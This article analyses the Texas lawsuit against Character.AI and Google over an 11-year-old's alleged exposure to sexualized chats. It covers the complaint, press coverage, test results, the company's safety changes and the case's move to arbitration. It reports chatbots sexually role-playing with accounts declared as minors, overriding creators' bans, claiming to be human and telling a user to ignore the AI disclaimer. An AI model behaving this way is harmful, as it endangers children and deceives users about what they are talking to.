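# The Texas lawsuit over an 11-year-old and "hypersexualized" chats on Character.AI

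## What the lawsuit says happened to the 11-year-old

Character.AI is a chatbot app where people type or speak with invented personalities called Characters. Users usually create a Character by supplying a name, a short description and an opening line. The company's large language model, software that generates text by predicting likely next words, then writes the Character's side of the conversation. Users have made millions of Characters, including imitations of celebrities, parents, girlfriends and therapists, according to the NPR story that Michigan Public ran as *Lawsuit*. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the app's maker, Character Technologies, Inc., in November 2021 after leaving Google, which had declined to release the chatbots they worked on there. In August 2024, Google hired both men back and licensed their company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion, but did not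 buy the company.

On 9 December 2024, two Texas mothers sued Character Technologies, its founders, Google and Google's parent Alphabet in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project brought the case for them. The same groups had sued in Florida that October over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, and the title page of the Texas filing carries the Florida case number. Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) lists the correct number, 2:24-cv-01014, which the court also stamped on every page.

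The families are identified only by their initials. B.R., the younger child, was 11 when the case began, and her mother, A.R., sued on her behalf. J.F. is a 17-year-old boy, and A.F. is his mother. In *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act*, the families' lawyers, Bergman, Jain and colleagues (2024), asked for damages and for an order taking the app offline until the company had fixed the app's defects. A complaint opens a lawsuit and states allegations that the court has not yet tested. The court never tested these allegations because the case ended in a settlement.

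### The eight paragraphs about B.R.

B.R.'s own story takes up paragraphs 117 to 124 of the complaint, about one page out of 126. According to the complaint, she was 9 and in third grade when a sixth grader at an after-school youth group showed her Character.AI. The lawyers write that it "looked and was rated like a child's app". Apple's store rated the app as suitable from age 12, three years above B.R.'s age, until July 2024, when the rating rose to 17.

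She then downloaded the app to her own device, "presumably registering as a user older than she was". The word "presumably" shows that the lawyers are inferring how she signed up. The complaint next alleges, "on information and belief", that B.R. used the app for almost two years. Lawyers use that phrase for an allegation the plaintiff believes but does not know at first hand. Almost two years is hard to reconcile with the other dates in the complaint. The lawyers put the launch of the mobile app at around May 2023, and A.R. discovered her daughter's use in October 2024, about seventeen months later. B.R. may have started on the website, which opened in September 2022, or the lawyers may have rounded up.

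The complaint mentions A.R.'s discovery in half a sentence, without explaining how she found out or what she saw on the device. She has since limited B.R.'s access to devices as much as possible. The lawyers allege that by then the app had encouraged a "behavioral dependency", which led the girl to seek it out at every opportunity despite her mother's efforts.

The allegation that made the news is in paragraph 122. The lawyers first make a general claim that the app most often recommends Characters built to engage in sexual activity. They then allege that the app exposed B.R. "consistently to hypersexualized interactions that were not age appropriate", and that this caused her "to develop sexualized behaviors prematurely" without her mother knowing. A chat log could do much to settle whether the exposure happened. Showing that it caused the behaviors would also require some account of how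 the girl behaved before and after, and a reason to attribute the change to the app rather than to anything else in her life at the time.

The lawyers also allege that the company collected B.R.'s personal information without notifying A.R. or getting her consent, both of which a federal privacy law requires for children under 13. They say the product will keep harming children as long as it shows such content to users "as young as 11 years old".

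In paragraph 132, outside the section on B.R., the lawyers allege that both children made clear they were minors, "including telling the bots that they were minors". A child could enter a false birth date at sign-up and still mention her real age in a chat. But the two statements have different implications for what the company could have known, and the lawyers don't reconcile them or quote a message in which B.R. gave her age.

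### What B.R.'s account lacks

The complaint does not quote any message between B.R. and a Character, name the Characters she talked to, or reproduce screenshots from her device. It also does not describe any of the "sexualized behaviors" or cite a doctor, therapist or teacher who observed them. It applies the word "hypersexualized" to the product, its training data and the children's experiences without defining it. A reader therefore cannot tell whether B.R. encountered flirtation, romantic role-play or explicit sex, or how often "consistently" means.

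Of the seven exhibits, A to G, five are transcripts of test conversations with the app, from a set of tests the lawyers rely on elsewhere, and two are magazine articles. The lawyers supply none of B.R.'s own conversations. This omission is most awkward where they argue harm to both children together, writing that it is evident from the children's "mental health decline" and "their conversations with C.AI bots" (C.AI is their abbreviation for the app). The eight paragraphs about B.R. describe no decline beyond the dependency and the unspecified behaviors.

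The lawyers give a reason for the lack of B.R.'s chats. In paragraph 99 they state that the families lack "access to the data showing all interactions" the two children had with sexual Characters. They repeat the point twice about Characters posing as therapists, adding that only the company holds the data and that the families will need discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant records. This explains why the record is incomplete, but it explains less well why none of B.R.'s chats appear, because J.F.'s mother faced the same obstacle and still captured dozens of messages from his phone. Perhaps nothing remained on B.R.'s device, or perhaps A.R. did see chats and understandably preferred to keep a young child's messages out of a public file. The lawyers do not explain, and what paragraph 99 says the families "do know" concerns only J.F.

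### J.F. and the message about killing parents

The complaint devotes more than sixty numbered paragraphs to J.F., over about twenty pages, many with screenshots. He is autistic and began using the app in April 2023, when he was 15. His mother alleges that he soon stopped talking almost entirely, lost twenty pounds, cut himself, and bit and punched her when she took his phone. She found the chats in November 2023. The screenshots show which Characters he talked to and what the model wrote for them. In one, a Character called Shonie describes hurting itself when sad. In others, Characters call his parents neglectful or controlling.

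The most quoted screenshot, which Popular Science's *AI chatbot suggested a teen kill his parents, lawsuit claims* transcribed, shows a chatbot's reply to J.F. about the limits on his phone use. The chatbot first criticizes "a daily 6 hour window" for using the phone, although the lawyers elsewhere give the limit as two hours of free time a day. It then writes, "You know sometimes I'm not surprised when I read the news and see stuff ...", and adds, "stuff like this makes me understand a little bit why it happens". The reply ends with "I just have no hope for your parents" and a frowning emoji.

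Those words express understanding for children who kill abusive parents, and they liken J.F.'s parents to such parents, but they do not tell him to kill anyone. The lawyers describe them more strongly in the complaint, and not always in the same way. In a heading, they write that the app encouraged J.F. to murder his parents. In the introduction, they say it informed him that murder "was a reasonable response" to screen-time limits, while in paragraph 61 they say it suggested that killing them "might be" one. Other screenshots lend some support to the word "encouraged", because they show a Character modelled on the singer Billie Eilish taunting him for not standing up to his parents and urging him to "just do something about it". Whether the messages together amount to encouragement to kill is a matter of judgement, but none of those in the complaint proposes it outright.

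Character.AI lets users rewrite a Character's replies and marks the rewritten replies as edited. The families' lawyers told NPR that nobody had edited any of the chat logs cited in the suit, Michigan Public reported.

Most headlines went further than the screenshot. Tech.co's *Chatbot Told Our Child to Kill Us, Say Parents in Lawsuit* presented the bot's sympathy as an instruction. The BBC's *Chatbot 'encouraged teen to kill parents over screen time limit'* and Fox Business' *AI chatbot encouraged teen to kill his parents, lawsuit claims* took the verb "encouraged" from the lawyers. The BBC story's opening line also said the chatbot told J.F. that murder was a "reasonable response", which is the lawyers' phrase and isn't in the message. In CNN's *An autistic teen's parents say Character.AI said it was OK to kill*, Duffy was more cautious than the headline, writing that a bot had "implied"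 J.F. could kill his parents. NPR used "hinted", which is about as close to the message as a single verb gets.

J.F. was 17 when his mother sued, but he was 15 or 16 when he read the message if it dates from before she found the chats in November 2023.

### How the press reported B.R.

Most of the coverage in December 2024 led with J.F. Bloomberg Government's *Autistic Teen's Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024) covered only him in its headline and opening. The Washington Post's *An AI companion suggested he kill his parents* (2024) drew on a long interview with A.F. and described J.F.'s screenshots as the "backbone" of the suit. It gave B.R.'s experience one sentence, worded as her mother's allegation. None of these reports quotes A.R., and their details about her daughter appear to come from the same eight paragraphs.

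The families' side said little more about B.R. The 10 December press release, Tech Justice Law Project's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals How Character.AI's Inherently Dangerous Product Designs Harm Children* (2024), mentioned two minors but described only the harms to J.F. A later case page, Tech Justice Law's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies*, added one sentence saying that the product had exposed both children to "abusive, hypersexualized content".

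NPR's story, as Michigan Public carried it, opened with B.R. using the app at age 9. It stated as fact that the app "exposed her" to such content and caused the premature behaviors, and the reporter did not call these things allegations until three paragraphs later. Character.AI would not discuss the suit and pointed to a separate model for teenagers. The technology site Futurism also led with B.R. and called her one of "the victims", though it attributed the details to the suit. Both outlets quoted a line about "life-threatening harms on thousands of kids" that is worded differently in the filed complaint, so they may have worked from an earlier draft.

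Outlets dropped the lawyers' qualifications as they summarised one another. The lawyers alleged, on information and belief, that the girl had used Character.AI for almost two years. The Washington Post reported this as an allegation of sexualized content "for two years". The introduction to KERA News' *Texas parents sue after AI chatbot suggests self-harm to child*, an interview with the Post's reporter, repeated the figure, and Newser's *Suit* (2024) ran the headline "Chatbot Subjected Girl to 2 Years of Sexual Content". The complaint does allege exposure throughout her use, so the change is small, but readers of the headline couldn't tell that the period was uncertain.

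Accounts also differed on her age. VICE and the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Complaint in A.F. on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) described a 9-year-old girl, without explaining that this was her age when she first saw the app and that she was 11 by the time of the suit. Popular Science wrote of "two teens" and never mentioned an 11-year-old. VICE also changed the alleged "interactions" into "imagery" and merged the two cases, making it seem that the chatbot had urged both children to kill their parents. Duffy's account was the most careful of these. It gave both ages, included the lawyers' "presumably" and used "allegedly" for the length of use.

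The Texas lawsuit could also be confused with a later one. Mealey's *Family Alleges AI Chatbot Carried On Sexual Chats With Child* (December 2025) reported that another family had sued the same company in federal court in Virginia over a different 11-year-old.

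## The families' case that the app's design was to blame

The families' lawyers had none of B.R.'s conversations to show, so they based their argument on the app's design. In *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act*, they tried to show that Character.AI produced sexual chats for children because of how the company had built it. Lawyers call this a design defect, which means that a product's design makes it unreasonably dangerous and a safer design was feasible. On this view, the app exposed B.R. to sexual chats while working as built, and she had not misused it.

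### How the argument runs

The lawyers first allege that the company trained its model on data sets known for explicit material, which can make a model more likely to produce sexual writing. They say the company also trained it on users' chats, including chats with children. If so, sexual exchanges with minors could make later ones more likely.

Their direct evidence about the data is weak. The supporting footnote cites three press reports, none of them about Character.AI. They cover a collection of books, a collection of images and how large technology firms gather data. The lawyers first write that such data sets may include "possible" child sexual abuse material, but they drop the word "possible" in the design-defect count. Still, the basic point needs little proof, because the model wrote sexual text in the lawyers' tests and had to have learned to do so from something.

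A Character's creator gives it a name, description and greeting, and can add a longer "definition", which often contains sample dialogue. According to the lawyers, the greeting is the only line in a chat that the creator writes, and creators can't read other people's chats with their Characters. Someone who meant to make a harmless Character therefore couldn't see that it had turned sexual with a child.

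The app also chooses which Characters to show people. The lawyers allege that most of these engage users sexually, which would mean that a child didn't have to search for them. They give no figures, and their wording is inconsistent. In paragraph 98, they say sexual Characters are "among" those the app recommends most often to vulnerable young people, but in the paragraph on B.R. they say these are the ones it recommends most often. Elsewhere they say Characters presented as therapists are also among the most recommended.

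Finally, the lawyers say the company could have made the app safer by restricting it to adults, limiting explicit material to users over 18, offering parental controls, giving young users protective default settings or choosing its training data more carefully. They also suggest making Characters seem less human, for example by removing "um", first-person pronouns and the dots that imitate someone typing. For B.R., the age limits and parental controls matter most. Making a Character seem less human might weaken a child's attachment to it, but wouldn't stop it from writing sexual text.

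The lawyers call a compulsory subscription fee a "reasonable" alternative design because it would help to keep children out, but they say in an earlier footnote that they are not alleging such a fee would be reasonable or adequate. The company's own actions are better evidence that alternative designs were feasible. It already ran a filter, and it launched new protections for minors in October 2024, after the Florida suit drew press attention.

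### The tests of June and August 2024

On 15 August 2024, a tester opened an account with a birth date of 15 August 2011, so the supposed user turned 13 that day. The lawyers say the technology industry knows that such dates are unlikely to be accurate, so the company had reason to doubt this one. The tester recorded the screen while spending just under an hour with Characters that the app recommended. The lawyers attached transcripts of two of the chats.

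One of the test chats, with a Character called CEO, became sexual. The tester, posing as a child, wrote 80 words, about 2% of the text, and the bot wrote 4,135. None of the tester's messages quoted in the body of the complaint is sexual. The app's filter raised warnings, but the sexual content continued.

The word count makes it hard to argue that the user had to push the chatbot into a sexual scene. It doesn't show how much the Character's creator had set up, because a name, greeting and definition can steer a conversation before the user types anything. The lawyers don't say who created CEO or what its definition contained.

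In an earlier test, in June 2024, a tester checked how closely the model followed a creator's instructions. The tester made a Character named after Beth Dutton, from the television drama *Yellowstone*, and specified that she would never fall in love, kiss anyone or be sexual. After a few exchanges, the model had her kiss the tester. A second Character told a story on request, despite an instruction never to tell one. A third, "Clean Talker", was instructed never to curse but listed curse words when the tester asked for them. In a new chat, it was more reluctant but still listed some.

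The Beth Dutton result is the one relevant to B.R. The lawyers note that a recognisable name can influence a Character's replies, so what the model had learned about the television character may have competed with the instruction. That would explain the failure, but a creator who writes "never be sexual" can still reasonably expect the app to follow it, especially when children use the app.

Together, the tests indicate that in the summer of 2024 the app could produce sexual chat for a user who had declared an age of 13, through a Character the app had recommended, and that a creator's ban on sexual behaviour could fail. They don't show what B.R. saw. They also don't show how often this happened, because the lawyers don't report how many chats the testers tried or how many stayed harmless.

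Some other evidence suggests that the August result was not a one-off. The lawyers reproduce App Store reviews from users who complained that Characters became sexually aggressive without provocation. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) cites an entry in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks and incidents, that describes sexualized roleplay with users posing as minors. Neither source reports how often this happens, and people who pose as children to test an app may behave differently from a real 9-year-old.

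The date of the August test helps the families a little. Their lawyers say the company changed the app's settings in July 2024, and they cite reviewers who complained that it had been far more graphic before. If the reviewers were right, the tester used a stricter version than the one B.R. had used for most of her time on the app. That would make B.R.'s account more plausible, but it cannot replace a record of her chats.

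### Who writes a Character's words

An obvious objection is that users made most of the Characters, which Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, calls "largely user-generated". Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. The families' lawyers therefore plead that Character.AI is itself an "information content provider", the statute's term for whoever creates or develops the content.

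The families have the better argument about the words themselves, but they go too far when they write that creators have no control over how a Character talks or acts. They concede elsewhere that a creator's instructions guide the model, and Clean Talker's reluctance in its second chat suggests the same. One of their exhibits, a Futurism article, describes a Character whose public profile advertised "pedophilic and abusive tendencies". If a user wrote that profile, the user bears some of the blame for what followed.

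It seems fairest to say that the creator supplies a premise and the company's model supplies the text. It is harder for the company to blame anyone else for the recommendation, because even if a stranger invented a sexual Character, the company's system recommended it to an account registered to a 13-year-old.

Winning this point could also create a problem for the families, because the more firmly they attribute the chatbot's words to the company, the easier it becomes for the company to claim them as its own protected speech. In the Florida case, the judge was "not prepared to hold" that AI output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, supports treating it as expression.

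### B.R.'s declared age, the app's rating and the cause of harm

The lawyers presume that B.R. registered as older than she was, so the company can answer that she misled it. In paragraph 132, they reply that both children told the bots they were minors. But they say only that the children "identified as minors" and/or made their ages clear in other ways, without specifying which B.R. did and which J.F. did. Even if B.R. did tell a Character her age, a court would still have to decide whether a message processed only by a computer gave the company knowledge of it.

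In a stronger reply elsewhere in the complaint, the lawyers allege that the app made no distinction between minors and adults in 2023, when J.F. was using it. B.R.'s use probably overlapped with his. If the allegation is right, her false birth date may have given her access to the app, but it didn't change what the app showed her. The August tester, who openly claimed to be 13, received sexual content. The lawyers add that the company did nothing to check the ages users gave, although children commonly lie about their age.

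The app-store rating gives B.R.'s case only limited support, because she was still 11 when her mother sued and so was never old enough even for the 12+ rating that the app carried until July 2024. A parent who followed the rating would have kept her off the app. The families answer that the rating was wrong for 12-year-olds too, and made an unsuitable product look like one for children.

That answer fits J.F.'s case better than A.R.'s. His parents had set Apple's controls to block anything rated above 12+, so the rating let him download the app without asking them. The lawyers allege that his mother relied on it. They don't allege that A.R. saw the rating, relied on it or had set any controls on her daughter's device. A 17+ rating might still have blocked her daughter's download, but only if such controls were in place.

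The harm is even harder to prove, because the lawyers infer it largely from its timing. They also cite research on adolescents' impulse control, but B.R. was 9 when she started using the app, and their main source for that research is about social media. A complaint only has to allege a plausible case, though. Medical records, expert witnesses and the company's chat logs would have come later if the case had continued.

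### The legal counts that matter for B.R.

The lawyers brought ten counts. The central one, design defect, is a strict liability claim, so the families would not have had to prove that the company was careless, only that a defective product caused the harm. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) includes the objection that courts can't foresee all the effects of liability without fault, and that such liability might discourage companies from releasing AI systems that do more good than harm. The lawyers also pleaded negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, so their case did not depend on a court rejecting that objection.

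In their failure-to-warn claim, the families argue that the company knew of dangers that parents didn't and should have recommended the app only for adults. They say they would have kept their children off it if they had known. This argument is harder to make for B.R., because her mother, A.R., didn't know she was using the app. A warning would have had to reach A.R. some other way, or work through the controls on the device.

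Another count, for negligence per se, accuses the company of breaking laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors. Under this doctrine, breaking a safety law itself counts as negligence. The count closely fits the allegation about B.R., but the lawyers don't name any statute in it.

The privacy count depends on B.R. alone, because the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects only children under 13, and J.F. was 15 when he began using the app. The act applies to services directed at children and to services whose operators actually know a user is under 13, so the dispute over what B.R. told the bots also matters to this count.

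This count has a more basic weakness, because private persons can't sue under COPPA. Only the Federal Trade Commission, certain other federal agencies and state attorneys general can enforce it, as a court explained in a ruling covered by Inside Privacy's *California District Court Tosses Kids Data Collection Suit*. The Texas lawyers still pleaded a COPPA violation as a separate count.

Families may be able to get around this by suing under state laws that forbid the same conduct. The California court had also rejected that approach, but an appeals court reversed the decision, according to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Holds COPPA Does Not Preempt Consistent State Law Claims*, and the FTC (2023) filed a brief supporting the reversal. The appeals court's decisions don't bind judges in Texas, though they might persuade one. The revived claims included unjust enrichment, which the Texas lawyers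 also brought, alleging that the company had profited from the children's data. That claim was probably a sounder basis than the COPPA count for a complaint about B.R.'s information.

### What the families asked the court to do

The families wanted an order taking the app offline until the defendants could show that it was safe. The order would apply to adults too, unless the company introduced a reliable way to check ages beyond asking for a birth date. It would also cover any technology derived from the app or trained on its users' data, which could have included the models that Google had licensed.

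The lawyers also listed narrower measures: filters for harmful content, a warning that the app is not suitable for minors, limits on the use of children's data, and "algorithmic disgorgement", which means deleting models built with improperly obtained data. Parts of the complaint seem to have come from the Florida case with little editing. The lawyers asked for "wrongful death damages", although both Texas children were alive. They also specified that the filters should catch self-harm content but did not mention sexual content.

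The question about data remained after the lawsuit ended. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its models and users' chats up for sale. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale and had counted 2.1 million minors' accounts in the data. Jones argued that the court should first establish whether the company had any right to the data behind its models.

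The families never got the shutdown they asked for. On 2 December 2026, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it had chosen a buyer and that the app would keep running under its new owner.

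## Character.AI's answer and its safety changes

Asked about the Texas suit in December 2024, a Character.AI spokesperson told NPR that the company doesn't comment on pending litigation, Michigan Public reported. The spokesperson did not discuss B.R. but said the company had guardrails on what chatbots could say to teenagers, including a separate model for them that "reduces the likelihood of encountering sensitive or suggestive content".

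The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied A.R.'s account in that answer. Companies often decline to discuss lawsuits against them, so this is not evidence for or against her account. The spokesperson was also describing the app as of December 2024, after A.R. had discovered that her daughter was using it. The phrase "reduces the likelihood" allows for some sexual content still reaching teenagers.

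Google said it was a separate company from Character.AI. Its spokesman, José Castañeda, said user safety was "a top concern" and that Google took a "cautious and responsible approach" to AI products. The families had accused Google of aiding and abetting, that is, of knowing that the founders planned to launch a dangerous product and giving them substantial help. Saying that the companies are separate doesn't answer that accusation. Shazeer and De Freitas did not respond to NPR's requests for comment.

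### The changes and what prompted them

Character.AI announced four main rounds of safety changes between October 2024 and October 2025. A.R. found out about the app in October 2024, so the changes came too late to affect most of what B.R. saw. They still show which protections the company could build and whether those would help another child who did what B.R. did.

The protections an underage child gets depend largely on the false age she gives. The app's minimum age was 13, so a 9-year-old had to claim to be older. If she claimed to be 14, she would get any protections the company had for minors, but at 18 she would get the adult version. The families' lawyers don't specify which age B.R. gave.

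Character.AI published its first list of new measures on 22 October 2024. It added a pop-up that showed a suicide prevention hotline when a user typed certain words, and said it had stepped up its efforts against "sensitive and suggestive content" for teenagers. By early November, it had also reworded the disclaimer in each chat to tell users that they were talking to an AI and should treat everything it wrote as fiction. The pop-up and the disclaimer would have reached a 9-year-old whatever age she gave, but neither would have stopped a sexual chat. The content measures might have helped only if she had claimed to be a teenager.

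The lawyers present these measures as a reaction to bad press about the Florida suit. But their own citations give the same date for the suit and the company's post, and the company could hardly have built the features in a day. *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection* (Anderson, 2024) relayed the company's statement that it had invested in safety over the previous six months. Still, the company itself connected the two events on 23 October, when it posted condolences to the Florida boy's family on X with a link to the new features. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* noted that the announcement itself didn't mention his death. Some of the work was probably already under way, and the suit probably influenced when the company announced it.

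On 12 December 2024, three days after the Texas suit, the company announced the teen model. According to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), the company said it had developed the model within the previous month. By that account, work began after the Florida suit but before the Texas one, so the Texas suit didn't prompt the model, although it may have hastened the announcement.

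Along with the teen model, Character.AI used "more conservative classifiers" for users under 18, according to company guidelines reproduced by ConductAtlas. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories such as allowed and forbidden, and a more conservative one blocks more borderline text. The company also let teenagers see only a "narrower set of Characters". These restrictions addressed two of the lawyers' complaints, about what the model wrote and which Characters the app offered to children. They would have covered B.R. if she had claimed to be between 13 and 17, but not if she had claimed to be an adult.

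In December 2024, Character.AI said that parental controls were coming, according to OODA Loop's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*. On 25 March 2025, it launched Parental Insights, a weekly email to parents. The email showed the teenager's average daily time on the app, the Characters they used most and the time spent with each, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). It did not include any of the conversations. The company called this version "an initial step".

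The email would almost certainly not have helped A.R., because the teenager has to invite the parent (ConductAtlas, *Teen-Initiated Parental Insights Tool*), and a child who has lied about her age to use an app has little reason to do so. Many parents are as unaware of their children's chatbot use as A.R. was. In *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), the advocacy group Common Sense Media told a US Senate committee that 7 in 10 teenagers used AI chatbots, but only 37% of their parents knew.

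On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end "open-ended chat", its core product, for everyone under 18. MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025) reported that these users would first be limited to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then lose access to it by 25 November. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with Characters. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that fewer than 10% of about 20 million monthly users reported being under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. That figure leaves out children who had claimed to be adults.

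The company attributed the ban to news reports and to regulators' questions about the content teenagers might see and the effects of open-ended chat "even when content controls work perfectly". Futurism pointed out that the company's post didn't mention the lawsuits. Mashable reported that Anand called the ban "the right thing to do" and referred to OpenAI's recent acknowledgement that long conversations can become unpredictable. Several families had sued by then, and the lawsuits very likely played a part. But the company never gave them as its reason, so the ban can't be taken as an admission that B.R.'s mother was right.

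With the ban, the company introduced age assurance, which means estimating or checking a user's age beyond asking for a birth date. An in-house model would estimate age partly from the kinds of Characters a person chose to talk to, according to *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. The Record reported that the company would combine its own methods with tools from Persona, an identity-checking firm.

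This was the only change designed to catch a child who had registered as an adult. Whether it would have caught B.R. depends on how accurate it is with young children. A 9-year-old who talks to cartoon characters might be easy to spot, but one who spends her time with romantic adult Characters could look older than she is.

A child may also reveal her age in the chat. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of age checks in popular chatbots, treats this as "actual knowledge" of the user's age under COPPA, the children's privacy law. If a court agreed, the lawyers' claim that both children told the bots they were minors would matter more.

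### The lawyers' objections

In *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act*, the families' lawyers called the company's safety features "illusory and ineffective". They pointed to their August 2024 test, in which the filter issued warnings while the sexual chat continued. They also objected to the new disclaimer, writing that the company had changed its colour from orange to white but not its size or position. When a tester asked a chatbot about the new wording, it insisted that it was a real person and suggested that the company might be testing the notice. In another test, on 29 November, a Character told a tester posing as a high-school student to ignore the disclaimer.

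The disclaimer tests are good evidence against one of the autumn measures, because the model's replies contradicted a warning displayed in the same chat. The filter test is weaker evidence, since it came two months before the October measures. None of the dated tests in the complaint came after the company announced the teen model, so the lawyers couldn't show whether that model worked.

Futurism also tested the suicide hotline pop-up in autumn 2024 and found that it rarely appeared, even when testers urgently said they intended to kill themselves. Little had changed weeks later. These results give some reason to doubt the company's descriptions of its safeguards, though they don't concern sexual content.

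### Independent tests in 2025

Common Sense Media tested the app with researchers from Stanford's Brainstorm lab after Character.AI introduced its teen model. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), dated 10 April, rated the app's risk "Unacceptable" and advised that nobody under 18 use it. The testers used accounts modelled on teenagers and looked for harms including unwanted sexual remarks and sexual conversations involving underage users.

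Testers found that the app refused many of their prompts, which suggests that the teen safeguards had some effect. But they still obtained sexual content from teen accounts. In voice mode, where the user speaks to the Character, some testers had conversations that seemed to have no teen guardrails at all. In one, a Character took part in sexual role-play with an account modelled on a 14-year-old, even though the tester had stated that age. Because the testers were trying to provoke such replies, their results don't show how often the safeguards would fail for an ordinary teenager.

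They also found that a teenager could get around the safeguards more easily by signing up with a fake birth date, Egypt Independent reported. B.R. presumably did this. The company replied that it cared "deeply about the safety of our users" and pointed to its recent safety features, according to Mashable. The company didn't address the voice-mode failure or the fake birth dates in that reply.

The most detailed test appeared in September 2025 in *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), by the parents' advocacy group ParentsTogether Action. The group worked with the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's online safety. Adult researchers spent about 50 hours talking to 50 Characters through accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15. They chose Characters that would appeal to each child and already had at least 5,000 interactions. They told each Character the child's age within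 the first five minutes of the opening conversation.

The researchers counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes. They counted each reply containing harmful content as one interaction, however many sentences it had. The largest category, with 296 replies, was grooming and sexual exploitation, which ranged from flirting to simulated sexual acts. All 296 came from Characters with adult personas. The researchers also counted 173 replies involving emotional manipulation, 98 involving violence or self-harm, 58 posing mental health risks and 44 containing racism or hate speech.

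One of the five fictional children, "Olivia", was in a situation close to B.R.'s. She was 12, too young for the app, so the researchers registered her as 13 and had her tell each Character her real age. Adult Characters still made romantic and sexual advances to her. Because the account was registered to a teenager, the company should have been serving it the teen model. These results suggest that even a child who gave a false teenage age, and then told the chatbot the truth, could encounter sexual content in 2025.

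The count is less useful as a measure of what an average child would see. After a 15-minute conversation with each Character, the researchers dropped the 24 that gave dull or repetitive replies and held longer conversations with the other 26. They also raised sensitive topics themselves in some chats. Both choices probably increased the number of harmful replies per hour. The sexual category is broad, so 296 isn't a count of explicit messages. But ParentsTogether Action published the full transcripts, so readers can check its judgements.

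According to Mashable, the company told The Washington Post that users had created two of the celebrity chatbots in the study, which imitated Timothée Chalamet and Chappell Roan, and that it had removed them. Removing two Characters does little to change the model that generated their replies. The researchers noticed that a Character they published themselves became available immediately, apparently without any safety review.

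Both studies mention B.R.'s case, but neither is separate evidence about it. Common Sense Media links to NPR's story and ParentsTogether Action links to The Washington Post's, and both stories relied on the lawsuit.

### What the company told Australia's regulator

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required Character.AI to answer questions about its safeguards from July to September 2025. The answers appear in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. The regulator didn't test the answers, but it expects companies to answer truthfully and can seek penalties in court.

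The company reported using classifiers to check what users typed and what its models generated, with stricter settings for under-18s. It also sent under-18s a notice after an hour on the app. It gave no error rate for its filters but said it monitored them in other ways, such as measuring how common harmful content was. It had 37 people working on safety, 16 of them moderators.

Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports about pornography and 1,527 about child sexual exploitation material as breaches of its rules. Prohibited sexual material was therefore still getting past the filters nearly a year after the first round of changes. The figures are worldwide and don't measure how many children saw such content.

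The company also confirmed that it fine-tuned, or further trained, its models on users' past chats, and said it first screened the chats for harmful content. The Texas lawyers had alleged that the company trained on users' chats, but its answer covers 2025, not the period when B.R. used the app.

eSafety concluded that the company had no robust age assurance during those months and relied on app-store ratings and the ages users gave. A child who claimed to be an adult could therefore still reach the adult version almost a year after A.R. discovered her daughter's use.

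### After the ban

Critics doubted from the start that the company could enforce the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how it would verify ages, and ParentsTogether welcomed the ban but called its enforcement unclear. One critic told Fortune that the company had kept the design features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent on chatbots.

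The ban also seems to have taken effect late in some countries. The company had announced a deadline of 25 November 2025, but eSafety says that in Australia the company ended under-18 chat and introduced age assurance in early 2026.

There is little public evidence on how well the ban works. In an undated review, Protect Young Eyes, which reviews apps for parents, found that the app wouldn't admit anyone who gave an age under 18. This protects children who give their real age, but it gives others a stronger reason to claim to be adults. In June 2026, *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reported that contractors for Meta, which has its own chatbots, had used fake teenage accounts to test several rivals, including Character.AI. A more useful test for a child like B.R. would use an account with an adult's birth date and a user who talks like a 9-year-old.

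## How the case ended and what no court decided

While Character.AI was changing its app, the Texas lawsuit made little progress because the two sides were arguing over whether it belonged in court. The company, its founders and Google asked the court to enforce the arbitration clause in the app's terms of service, which called for a private hearing instead of a court case.

The families replied in March 2025 that the arbitration clause was "buried" in the terms and couldn't bind children, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025). But they agreed to let an arbitrator decide whether the clause applied to them, complaining that the defendants' "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy had left them "no practical choice".

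J.F.'s mother later said the company had made clear that the families would otherwise be "stuck in appeals for years". The threat was realistic because, under federal law, a defendant who asks for arbitration and loses can appeal immediately, and the case normally stops until the appeal is over.

On 23 April, Judge Roy S. Payne granted the requests for arbitration. MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025) reported that his brief order referred only to "reasons orally assigned". The families had already agreed to arbitrate, so the order doesn't show that Payne thought the clause bound a 9-year-old. The lawsuit was now stayed, or paused by court order.

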